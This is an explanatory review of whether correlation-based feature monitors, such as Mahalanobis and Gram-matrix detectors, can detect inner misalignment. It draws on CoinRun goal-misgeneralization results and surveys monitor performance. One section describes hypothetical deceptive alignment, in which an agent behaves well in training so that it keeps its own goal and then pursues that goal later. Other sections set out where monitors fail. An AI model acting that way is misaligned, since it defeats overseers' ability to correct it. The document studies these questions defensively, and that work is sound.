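# Correlational feature monitoring as a way to detect inner misalignment

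## Inner misalignment and the proposal to detect it from feature correlations

Correlational feature monitoring checks a neural network's internal computation while it runs. A network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers, and on familiar data those numbers rise and fall together in regular ways. A correlation monitor records that pattern on a reference set, which is data that its builders treat as normal, and then scores each new input by how far its numbers depart from the pattern. Detectors of this kind are an established tool for catching inputs that are strange or that someone has tampered with. Some people have proposed that their alarms might also reveal inner misalignment, in which a trained model pursues a goal different from the one that its developers meant the training objective to instil.

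### Learned features

Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. A learned feature is a quantity that can be read from a single activation or, more often, from a weighted combination of several. These features form during training, without a programmer specifying them.

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines a network that plays CoinRun, a side-scrolling video game in which the player dodges enemies and traps to collect a coin at the end of the level. At each moment, the network receives a small image of the screen and produces a policy (a probability for each available move) and a value estimate (a prediction of the reward still to come). Hilton and colleagues ran a few thousand game images through the network and sorted the activations of one layer into sixteen combinations. Most had a meaning a person could name. One responded to coins,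 and others to buzzsaws, long left-facing walls or the ends of platforms.

To check that the network used what they had found, the researchers edited its weights to blind it to buzzsaws. Over 10,000 levels, the share that the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its losses to other hazards hardly changed. But the edit only partly blinded the agent. When the researchers instead made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to them, so the network evidently had another way of detecting buzzsaws.

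Features like these are correlated. For example, if coins always stand beside a wall, a coin feature and a wall feature will tend to be active on the same images. A correlation monitor records this kind of pattern.

Language models have features too, and some are more relevant to safety research. OpenAI's *Emergent Misalignment* reports an internal pattern that grows more active when a model behaves in a misaligned way. Reducing the pattern's activity could make the model more aligned, and increasing it could make the model less aligned.

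### The training objective and the learned goal

To train a model, developers choose an objective, a way of scoring behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its behaviour scores well. The objective guides these adjustments, but the algorithm doesn't copy it into the model.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, supplied much of the vocabulary for the gap this leaves. They call the score that drives training the base objective. A trained model might itself be an optimizer, searching through possible plans for those that do well by some criterion represented inside it. They call such a model a mesa-optimizer and its internal criterion the mesa-objective. The inner alignment problem is then to make the mesa-objective match the base objective, while the outer alignment problem is to make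 the base objective match what the developers want. Assuming that the model acts optimally by its own criterion, they write the relationship as

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_{\theta})\right], \qquad \pi_{\theta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters and π for its policy. Training picks the parameters whose policy earns the best base score. The mesa-objective enters only by way of the policy, so if two mesa-objectives lead to the same behaviour on the training data, the score cannot separate them.

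Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which every door is red. An agent rewarded for reaching doors will do equally well in training whether it has learned to reach doors or to reach red things. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may head for the doors or, just as skillfully, for the red objects. The ambiguity can remain even when the training data shows which goal is rewarded. In another of their examples, pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay makes it possible to tell that the lamp, not the button, determines the reward, but an agent that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight will both press the button as often as they can.

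That definition of inner alignment covers only models that search. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader one. It defines inner misalignment as a discrepancy between the objective that developers build into training and the objective that best describes what the model does. A model can be misaligned in this sense without explicitly representing a goal.

### Goal misgeneralization

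One form of inner misalignment is goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a proxy goal that matches the intended one in training, and competently pursues the proxy when the two no longer match. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations, the best known of which uses CoinRun.

In their training levels, the agent started on the left and the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. After training, the agent reliably reached the end of the level. The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin. Going right and getting the coin had earned identical rewards throughout training, and the agent had learned to go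 right. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent far more likely to go for it.

Identifying which wrong goal the agent had learned required another test, because running right and running to the end wall also coincide in ordinary levels. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached it, the agent passed through and kept going right. The agent's value estimate, however, followed a different proxy for the coin. It peaked when the agent stood just before the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on it.

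The word "competently" in the definition excludes failures of capability. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must visit coloured spheres in the right order and learns in training to follow an expert partner. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability and not goal misgeneralization. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent showed goal misgeneralization. It skilfully followed the partner even though it could observe its rewards going steadily negative.

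Langosco and colleagues put the same distinction in terms of probability. They compare the probability of the observed behaviour τ under a family of agents pursuing some reward, p_agent(τ), with its probability under a family of policies that optimize nothing, p_device(τ). Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward under test conditions is low and, on average, p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ). The calculation is feasible in a small grid world but quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. They also note that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization, so CoinRun is a case of inner misalignment in Shah and colleagues' sense but has not been shown to be one in Hubinger and colleagues' stricter sense.

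### Deceptive alignment

The other form is more worrying and, in Hubinger and colleagues' paper, entirely hypothetical. In deceptive alignment, a model with an unintended goal behaves well in training because doing so serves that goal. In their toy example, an agent moves on a three-by-three grid. The base objective rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five episodes. Only the first two episodes are training, and if the agent goes to B in either, the training algorithm will change its objective to match the intended one. An agent that knows this does better to go to A in both training episodes, because it then keeps its objective and can go to B in the remaining three, whereas going to B immediately would get it there only once.

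According to Hubinger and colleagues, a deceptive model would need an objective that extends past the next parameter update and some model of the objective that training selects for. It would also have to expect the threat of modification to end at some point. Shah and colleagues count the deceptive model as an extreme product of goal misgeneralization, and stress that it would act exactly like a well-behaved model throughout training. A CoinRun agent that runs right has no such understanding of its situation, and it fails as soon as someone moves the coin.

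### Melo's project

*Inner Misalignment as a Correlation Problem* (Gabriel Melo, 2024) proposes detecting inner misalignment with a correlation monitor. Melo wrote it as a student project for the March 2024 AI Alignment course run by BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, and BlueDot picked it as one of the top submissions. According to AI Safety Fundamentals, the website for BlueDot's courses, students worked on these projects part-time for four weeks, which is a short time to connect two research fields. The project deserves attention mainly because it concisely states an idea that many people find natural.

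Melo attributes inner misalignment to spurious correlations in the training data, which are regularities that predict the right answer in training but that the developers did not want the model to rely on, such as the coin's position in CoinRun. Melo proposes modeling the correlations among the network's learned features with a covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of features varies together. The method then scores each new input by its Mahalanobis distance, which is how far the input lies from the average of the reference data, adjusted for how the features vary and correlate in that data. The project has two versions, Simple Mahalanobis and Class Mahalanobis. Judging by their names, the simple version fits one pattern to all the reference data and the class version accounts for each example's category.

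Melo used a public benchmark called OpenOOD to test the detectors on two kinds of input: adversarial examples, which someone has altered slightly to make the model get them wrong, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike those in the reference or training data. Melo reports that Class Mahalanobis performed strongly on adversarial examples, that results on OOD inputs were mixed, and that both methods added very little computation. The published summary contains no figures, so readers can't judge how strong the adversarial results were. The mixed OOD results are consistent with a later paper, *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, in which Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) found that the performance of such detectors varies widely with the network that supplies the features.

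Researchers normally report a detector's performance using recall, the false-positive rate and AUROC. A detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score is above a threshold that the user sets. Recall is the share of bad inputs that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Suppose that 10 inputs in 1,000 are bad, and that a detector flags 8 of them along with 50 of the 990 harmless ones. Its recall is 80% and its false-positive rate is about 5%, but 50 of the 58 inputs it flags are harmless. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random bad input above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

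All of these measures depend on what the tester counts as a bad case. In Melo's experiments, a bad case is an adversarial or unfamiliar input.

### The argument in four premises

The reasoning that leads from a covariance matrix to a model's goals has four premises, the last of which leans on the others:

1. Inner misalignment comes from spurious correlations in the training data.
2. The correlations among a network's learned features record the regularities of its training.
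3. An input that breaks one of those regularities shows up as a large distance from the reference data.
4. A large distance is therefore a sign of inner misalignment.

CoinRun shows why the proposal is attractive. The coin and the end wall appear together in training, so their features are likely to be active together. When the coin is moved to the middle of the level, it has no wall beside it, a combination absent from training. A monitor might well flag that image, and the agent's wrong goal becomes visible on these same levels.

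The claim that inner misalignment comes from spurious correlations has good support for goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues argue that this failure can occur only if some proxy correlates with the intended objective in training and stops correlating with it later. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes the CoinRun result in the same way. Newer support comes from work on language models. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) describes how further training on a curated dataset can tie a task to unintended factors, such as a misaligned persona or a political slant, because the curation has entangled those factors with the task. But a correlated proxy is only a necessary condition. Langosco and colleagues state that its presence does not guarantee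 that a model will learn it. Many spurious correlations also produce ordinary mistakes with no coherent goal behind them.

Deceptive alignment fits the claim much less well. A spurious correlation may explain how the model acquired the wrong goal, since Hubinger and colleagues expect a deceptive model to end up with an objective that happened to match the base objective on the training data. But it does not explain why the model keeps behaving well. The model does so because it understands what training rewards, and this behaviour could survive the more varied data that corrected the CoinRun agent. *Inner Alignment*, an encyclopaedia entry on the forum LessWrong, similarly explains the basic failure as a correlation that breaks between training and deployment, then lists deceptive alignment and distribution shift as separate sub-problems.

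The first and second premises also use "correlation" in different senses. The CoinRun agent is misled by a correlation between a proxy, going right, and the reward for getting the coin, whereas a covariance matrix records correlations between internal features. The two coincide in CoinRun because the coin's position is responsible for both. But a covariance matrix also records many regularities that have no bearing on the goal. When Hilton and colleagues trained a CoinRun network on only 100 levels, its features responded to irrelevant background objects, and a monitor fitted to that network would have recorded how those features varied together too.

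Melo's adversarial results support the third premise, that a broken regularity shows up as a large distance. The OOD results support it less consistently, and better figures would make both sets of results clearer. The experiments do not test the fourth premise, that a large distance is a sign of misalignment. Testing it would require comparing a model known to have learned a wrong goal with a similar model that learned the right one, and neither task includes such a pair.

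## How a correlation monitor works and what it is known to detect

A correlation monitor needs a trained network, a reference set, and a place in the network to read features from. For image classifiers, most recent work uses the last layer before the output, which represents each picture as a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. The monitor analyzes these features with ordinary statistics, without retraining the network.

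### The basic calculation

The builder first runs the reference set through the network and saves the activations x₁, …, xₙ. From these come the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^{\top}$$

The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the individual features, and the other entries measure how each pair varies together. With 512 features there are 131,328 separate entries to estimate, so the reference set has to be large. A new input with activations x then gets the score

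$$d^2 = (x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

which is the square of its Mahalanobis distance. Without the Σ⁻¹ in the middle, this would be ordinary squared distance.

The last step is to set the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. The builder chooses a false-positive rate, say 5%, scores some normal inputs that weren't used in the fitting, and sets the threshold at the value that 5% of them exceed. None of the steps requires an example of a bad input. This is useful because nobody has a collection of future failures to learn from, but it also means that the builder never specifies what kind of departure from normal to look for.

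Two features are enough to show what Σ⁻¹ does. Suppose that a game-playing network has one feature for "coin near" and another for "wall near", each standardised to have mean 0 and variance 1, and that they correlate at 0.9 on the reference data. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d^2(a,b) = \frac{a^2 + b^2 - 1.8\,ab}{0.19}$$

At the input (2, 2), the coin and wall features are both high. At (2, −2), the coin feature is high and the wall feature is low. Both inputs are about 2.8 from the mean in ordinary distance, but d² is 0.8/0.19, or about 4.2, for the first and 15.2/0.19, or 80, for the second. If the features follow a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, a 5% false-positive rate puts the threshold at about 6.0, so the monitor flags only the coin without a wall.

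An equivalent formula makes the reason plainer. Any covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, called principal components, along which the data vary independently of one another in the sense that their correlations are zero. If λᵢ is the variance of the reference data along direction i and yᵢ is how far the new input lies from the mean in that direction, then

$$d^2 = \sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

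In the example, one direction is the sum of the two features, with variance 1.9, and the other is their difference, with variance 0.1. Both inputs have a squared displacement of 8, the first entirely along the sum and the second entirely along the difference. Dividing by the variances gives the same two scores as before, 8/1.9 and 8/0.1, so a departure of a given size scores higher in a direction where the reference data vary less.

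An input can also get a large score when the correlation holds. The input (4, 4) fits the correlation perfectly but still scores about 16.8, well above the threshold, because both features are unusually strong.

### One mean or one for each class

A classifier's features tend to form clusters, one for each category, and a single mean can fall in the empty space between them. In 2018, Lee and colleagues therefore proposed a class-conditional version, which has become the standard one. It computes a separate mean μ_c for each class c but a single covariance matrix, estimated from how far each example lies from the mean of its own class. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

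$$d^2_{\text{class}} = \min_c\ (x-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu_c)$$

In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) explain the reasoning behind the shared matrix but call its assumption implausible. The assumption is that the features of every class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. If they did, the probability of each class given x would have exactly the mathematical form that a neural classifier's output layer computes, which is why a trained classifier's features might be expected to fit the assumption. Kamoi and Kobayashi show a small network whose features visibly don't fit it, because each cluster stretches out from the centre in a different direction.

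The choice of version also changes which correlations the monitor records. The version with a single mean records every correlation in the reference data, including those that exist only because classes differ. For instance, if ducks appear on water and pigeons on land, "webbed feet" and "water" will correlate across the whole set. They might not correlate within the duck photographs alone, and the class-conditional Σ would then omit this correlation, which would appear only in the positions of the class means.

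A third version, Relative Mahalanobis, subtracts the single-mean distance from the class distance. The subtraction is meant to discount whatever makes an input unusual in general and keep what makes it a poor fit to every class.

### Correlations within a single image

A covariance matrix summarises many inputs. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, used a kind of correlation that each image has on its own. A convolutional network applies the same set of filters at every position in an image, so each filter produces a map of where it responds and how strongly. To compare two filters, the method multiplies their maps position by position and adds up the results. The total is large when both respond strongly in the same places. If the rows of F hold the maps for one layer, the table of these totals for all pairs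 is the Gram matrix

$$G = F F^{\top}, \qquad G^{p} = \left(F^{p}\,(F^{p})^{\top}\right)^{1/p}$$

where the second form first raises every activation to the power p, so that the strongest responses count for more. Sastry and Oore use every power from 1 to 10.

For each class, layer, power and pair of filters, the method records the lowest and highest value among the training images that the network assigned to that class, so it doesn't need to estimate a mean or covariance. When the network labels a new image "dog", the method compares the image's values with the ranges for dogs. A value inside its range adds nothing to the score, and a value outside adds its distance past the limit, divided by that limit. With a range of 10 to 20, for example, a value of 25 adds 5/20, or 0.25. The method sums these deviations within each layer, divides each sum by that layer's average deviation on held-out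 normal images, and adds the results. The threshold is again the 95th percentile for normal images.

The Gram method is meant to detect a mismatch between a network's answer and how the network computed it. Sastry and Oore tested it on 24 combinations of network, training set and unfamiliar image set, and report that it beat earlier methods on 15 and tied on 6. In a typical case, a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, was shown images from another collection, TinyImageNet. The method flagged 94.8% of the TinyImageNet images at a 5% false-positive rate. The Mahalanobis detector flagged 90.9%, even though it had been tuned on samples from TinyImageNet. However, the Gram method did poorly when the unfamiliar images closely resembled the training images, as with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

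Two of Sastry and Oore's side findings matter for interpreting the alarms. The early layers of the network, which respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures, separated familiar from unfamiliar images much better than the late layers did. Replacing the full table of pairs with one total for each filter, to save computing time, changed the results by less than half a percentage point. It therefore seems to have mattered little which pairs of features had stopped behaving normally, though in the case of the coin and the wall one would want to know which pairs had changed.

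### Where the detecting power comes from

For their main result, Kamoi and Kobayashi used the Mahalanobis detector to detect pictures of house numbers with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The network's last layer has 512 features, but the first nine principal components account for almost all of their variance. Kamoi and Kobayashi split the sum Σ yᵢ²/λᵢ into two parts and scored the images with each part alone.

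The nine high-variance components gave an AUROC of 0.881. The remaining 503 gave 0.941, slightly better than the 0.939 from all 512. On the network's actual task, classifying CIFAR-10 images, a simple classifier using only the nine high-variance components labelled 94.05% of images correctly, compared with 94.11% using all 512. A classifier using only the other 503 labelled 20.48% correctly, where guessing would get 10%.

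The components that contributed most to detection therefore had very little to do with distinguishing classes such as cats and trucks. Unfamiliar images varied more than familiar ones even along components 370 to 420, where familiar images hardly vary. The score divides by the variance λᵢ, which is tiny for these components, so a small excess produces a large score. Kamoi and Kobayashi also found that the single-mean version, which ignores classes, reached the same AUROC of 0.939 as the class-conditional version.

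This makes it hard to treat a high score as evidence about what drives a network's decisions. An image can lie far from the reference data along hundreds of minor components while the network labels it in the normal way, using the first nine. The monitor would be right to flag the image as unusual, but the unusual components might have had no influence on the output.

A reasonable defense of the proposal is that Kamoi and Kobayashi measured usefulness on normal images, where a direction can look useless simply because the data barely vary along it. In the two-feature example, the low-variance direction is the difference between "coin near" and "wall near". This difference barely helps to predict reward in training, when the coin and the wall nearly always appear together, but it is what distinguishes getting the coin from reaching the wall. A monitor for goal misgeneralization should therefore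 be sensitive to at least some low-variance directions.

The score adds up contributions from hundreds of directions, so the total alone doesn't show which ones contributed most. Breaking it down by direction does, but it doesn't show whether the network's choice depends on those directions. Testing that requires intervening on the network, as Hilton and colleagues did when they edited a CoinRun agent to make it partly blind to buzzsaws.

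The finding also does not hold for every network. Janiak and colleagues repeated this kind of analysis on larger and newer vision models, adding components one at a time, starting from either the highest or the lowest variance. In one model, the low-variance components accounted for most of the performance, as in Kamoi and Kobayashi's network. Some of the others came close to their best performance with only a few high-variance components, while others needed most of the components. To know which features trigger a given monitor's alarms, a builder has to check that monitor's network.

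Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, report a case in which the recorded correlations made a detector worse. They fitted a class-conditional model to the features of a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, then gradually blended the model's covariance matrices into the identity matrix, which treats all features as uncorrelated and equally variable. As they did this, the model fit the normal data less well but got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images.

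### How well it detects unfamiliar images

Papers in this field usually report the share of unfamiliar images that a detector misses when its threshold lets 95% of familiar images through. (They call this a false-positive rate, because they count familiar images as the positives. In the more natural usage, it is the share missed at a false-positive rate of 5%.)

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports the broadest recent test of the Mahalanobis detector. The test used 44 networks that classify ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and measured how well the detector flagged images from five other collections. The class-conditional detector missed 42.5% of these images on average. Its miss rate ranged from 19.7% on the best network to 95.5% on the worst, where it did no better than flagging images at random.

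Müller and Hein traced much of this to the assumption that the features form Gaussian clouds of the same shape. If they did, feature vectors within a class would all have similar lengths. In many networks the lengths vary widely, both within and between classes, so the Mahalanobis score partly measures length. Images that produce short vectors score as normal regardless of their content. This explains why the detector sometimes accepts a plain black square as a familiar photograph, a weakness earlier researchers had noticed. With one of the networks, the detector failed 14 of 17 simple tests that used synthetic images of this sort.

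Their remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before doing anything else. With that change the detector passed all 17 tests, and the average share of missed images fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. It improved on 41 of the 44 networks. The best network now missed 17.7%, while the worst still missed more than half. The size of the effect depends on both the network and the images, as two of the networks show:

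| Images to detect | ConvNeXtV2-B, original | ConvNeXtV2-B, normalised | SwinV2-B, original | SwinV2-B, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 53.8% | 46.9% | 81.4% | 62.0% |
| NINCO | 30.3% | 22.4% | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| Textures | 30.4% | 26.5% | 41.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenImages-O | 9.4% | 7.8% | 23.2% | 9.7% |
| iNaturalist | 1.4% | 1.3% | 3.5% | 1.6% |

*Share of unfamiliar images missed when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones, from Müller and Hein.*

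A network's accuracy on its own task does not reliably predict how well a monitor will work on it. SwinV2-B classifies 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, but the original detector missed 58.2% of the NINCO images when applied to it. The detector missed only 31.3% when applied to an older type of network with 84.5% accuracy.

Janiak and colleagues report that the geometry of the network's features on familiar data predicts how well a monitor will work. They multiply two measurements. The first is local intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions in which an image's nearest neighbours spread out. The second is how steeply the variances within a class fall off from the largest component to the smallest. Across models, the product correlates with detection performance at about 0.85 in absolute value, and lower products go with fewer misses. A builder can calculate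 both measurements from the reference data alone, so it should be possible to get some warning that a monitor will work badly before relying on it.

They also make Müller and Hein's remedy adjustable. They divide a feature vector z by its length raised to a power β, so that β = 0 leaves the features unchanged and β = 1 normalises them fully, as in the original remedy. The best β varied considerably between networks and was sometimes negative. Choosing β for each network from the geometry of its familiar data reduced the average share of misses over 12 networks from 36.0% to 35.3%. This small gain suggests that most of the remaining misses have other causes.

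Many of the missed images resemble familiar ones. With normalised features, Janiak and colleagues' detector missed 20.6% of images from the three easier collections and 59.0% from the two harder ones, NINCO and SSB-hard. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the same pattern for distance-based detectors in general. These detectors rely on unfamiliar images landing far from the training data in feature space, but images that resemble the training data often don't. This is a problem for the CoinRun case, because a level with the coin in a new place contains the same coin, walls and hazards in a different arrangement, which is surely closer to the harder collections than to the easier ones.

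Li and colleagues argue that better formulas won't fix this, because training rewards a classifier only for learning features that help it tell its own classes apart. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had not needed to distinguish dogs from cats during training, so it represented the dogs much like cats, and the Mahalanobis detector scored an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

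To find out how much of the problem lies in the features and how much in the distance measure, Li and colleagues trained an oracle, a simple classifier given labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. They treat anything the oracle cannot separate as undetectable by any detector that uses the same features. On a difficult test set, the oracle fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC, even with a very large model trained on internet-scale data. Irrelevant features caused most of the remaining shortfall. When the researchers picked the principal components that best exposed one particular set of unfamiliar images, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But those components made detection worse on other sets, so a builder who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect has no way to choose the right components.

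Their title calls this answering the wrong question. The detector measures whether an input's features lie far from those in training, while its users want to know whether the input came from a different source. For inner misalignment, the detector's measurement may be more useful, since the worry is about what happens inside the network, but only if the network has features for the things that matter. An agent that has learned to run right may never have developed a separate feature for the coin. Moving the coin would then hardly change its activations, and the monitor would raise no alarm while the agent ignored the coin it was supposed to collect.

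Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also a different task from predicting bad outputs. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) tested detectors on medical images and found that those based on features were better at spotting unfamiliar inputs than those based on the network's own confidence, but worse at predicting when the network would be wrong. Adding a feature-based detector to a diagnostic system could therefore reduce its accuracy, because the detector rejects images that the network would have handled correctly.

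### Adversarial examples and unintended cues

The results on adversarial examples are stronger, at least against attacks not designed to evade the monitor. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested the class-conditional detector on six combinations of network and dataset. Against the simplest attack, which changes every pixel in a single step, its AUROC was at least 0.996 on all six. Against DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network, it ranged from 0.776 to 0.957. These detectors were trained on examples of the same attack they were tested on. When they were trained only on the simple attack, the range for DeepFool dropped to 0.739 to 0.942. These findings make Melo's strong adversarial results believable, but attackers who know how a detector works can often craft inputs that defeat it.

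Would catching adversarial examples bring anyone closer to catching a wrong goal? The best case for thinking so comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature f as useful if it correlates with the correct label y, which is +1 or −1, and as robust if it stays useful after an attacker has made the worst small change δ that the rules allow:

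$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\left[y\, f(x)\right] > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\ y\, f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" claims that ordinary images contain many features that help predict the label but are not robust. These patterns are too faint or too strange for people to notice. A classifier uses them because training rewards it for accuracy. An attacker can then fool the classifier just by flipping these patterns, leaving the visible content alone.

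To test this, they altered each training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. A picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog to a person. They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. It got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on a simplified version of ImageNet, compared with 95.3% and 96.6% after normal training.

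They also ran a harsher version in which a fixed rule determined the new label from the old one, so that everything visible in the training pictures pointed to the wrong class. The network still reached 43.7% and 64.4% accuracy. It must have learned from the alterations, so they contained patterns that predict the class in ordinary photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues also connect this to the Mahalanobis distance. They analyse a simple problem with two Gaussian classes, in which an attacker pays a cost C for the size of each alteration, measured in ordinary distance. For data with d dimensions and covariance Σ, the extra loss that the attacker can cause is

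$$\operatorname{tr}\left[\left(I + (C\,\Sigma - I)^{-1}\right)^2\right] - d$$

For a given total variance, the extra loss is smallest when all directions have equal variance and no features correlate. With the covariance matrix from the coin-and-wall example and C = 20, the extra loss is about 3.05, compared with 0.22 for two uncorrelated features with the same total variance. The attacker does best by moving in the low-variance direction, where a step that is small in ordinary distance is large in Mahalanobis distance. This helps explain why a detector that divides by λᵢ is good at catching such attacks, although the theorem is about the input data of a toy problem, not the internal features of a deep network.

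On this account, a classifier has learned cues that its developers never meant it to use, an attacker exploits them, and the monitor responds. This partly resembles what the proposal needs. Ilyas and colleagues' faint patterns keep predicting the right answer in new photographs of the same kind, and fail when someone deliberately reverses them. The CoinRun agent's cue, however, was easy to see, and it failed as soon as the levels changed, without an attacker.

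Not every adversarial example necessarily exploits a learned cue. Ilyas and colleagues mention adversarial examples that another researcher built to avoid useful features, and a network trained on those learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a different explanation. Networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap, and an attacker can change one by slightly changing all the others that share its neurons. The paper's experiments support overlap as at least one cause. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) develops a similar account. If overlap is the cause, an adversarial alarm reflects how tightly a network packs its features, and a network that had learned exactly the right cues could also trigger it.

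*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, NeurIPS 2022) provides more direct evidence. It found that adversarial training, the usual defence against adversarial attacks, can increase a network's reliance on spurious features. In adversarial training, developers attack the network's inputs during training so that it learns to resist. If adversarial weakness and reliance on spurious features were the same problem, this defence should reduce both.

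Moayeri and colleagues use a game to explain why a model can become harder to attack by relying on features it should ignore. Suppose a model predicts from a few core features, which really determine the answer. An attacker with a limited budget can concentrate it on those few. If the model also gives some weight to spurious features, such as the background of a photograph, the attacker has to spread the same budget more thinly. They show that, in a linear model, the best defence generally puts weight on spurious features, even when the best model without an attacker gives them none.

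They then tested 20 adversarially trained image networks. One test pastes objects onto backgrounds taken either from photographs of the same class or from random ones, and measures how much accuracy drops with the random backgrounds. A standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy and an adversarially trained one lost 18.9%. The effect depended on how the researchers limited the attacker during training. Nine of the ten networks trained with a limit on the total size of the change to an image relied on backgrounds more than standard networks did, compared with only five of the ten trained with a limit on the change to any single pixel.

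In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues tested the link in the other direction by tinting the CIFAR-10 images so that colour partly revealed the class. The stronger they made this spurious cue, the better the trained network resisted attack, as long as the test images had the same tint.

None of this refutes Ilyas and colleagues, and Moayeri and colleagues say that the backgrounds they studied may be a different kind of feature from the ones attackers exploit. But a background resembles the CoinRun wall much more than an invisible pattern of pixels does. A developer who chose between networks by how well they resisted adversarial examples could end up with the one that relied more on the wall.

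## Why an unusual input does not show a wrong goal

In the last step of the argument, Melo treats a large distance from the reference data as a sign of inner misalignment. But that distance only measures how one input compares with the reference set, whereas a goal is a disposition of the model that shows in its behavior across many inputs. The CoinRun agent that learned to run right had that disposition on every level it played, including the training levels, where the coin was beside the wall and nothing was unusual.

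### Four combinations

Either kind of input can go with either kind of goal:

| | Intended goal | Unintended goal |
|---|---|---|
| Usual input | An agent that learned from coins in many places plays a level with the coin at the end, and gets it | The agent that runs right plays a training level, and gets the coin |
| Unusual input | An agent that learned from coins near the end of the level meets one near the start, and gets it | The agent that runs right meets a coin in the middle of the level, and runs past it |

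The monitor separates the rows of this table. A developer looking for misalignment needs to separate the columns.

In one experiment, Shah and colleagues spread the training coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then went for coins placed anywhere. A monitor fitted to those training levels might well flag a coin near the start as unusual, but it would be a mistake to treat the alarm as a sign of a wrong goal, because the agent would still be pursuing the coin as intended.

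Even when the input is unusual and the agent's goal is wrong, its behavior in a single level often doesn't reveal the wrong goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, an agent that had trained with the coin always at the right-hand end still got the coin in 59.13% of levels after the researchers moved it. A baseline that ignored the coin and chose at random among moves to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. Someone watching one level would therefore more often than not see the misaligned agent do what its developers wanted, and would have to compare many levels to detect its goal.

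Whether a goal is wrong also depends on what the developers wanted, which is outside the network. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is goal misgeneralization if the developers wanted it to collect lines, but correct behavior if they wanted it to collect yellow things. The activations are the same either way, so a score computed only from activations cannot distinguish the two cases.

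Engineers who build monitors for safety-critical systems have dealt with a simpler version of this confusion. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) distinguish inputs that are unlike the training data from inputs that the network gets wrong. Whether an input is unlike the training data depends only on the task and the data, while whether it is misclassified also depends on the network. When they doubled the brightness of CIFAR-10 photographs, their network still labelled 80.4% correctly, compared with 93.7% of the originals, so a monitor that rejected all the brightened photographs would mostly discard correct answers.

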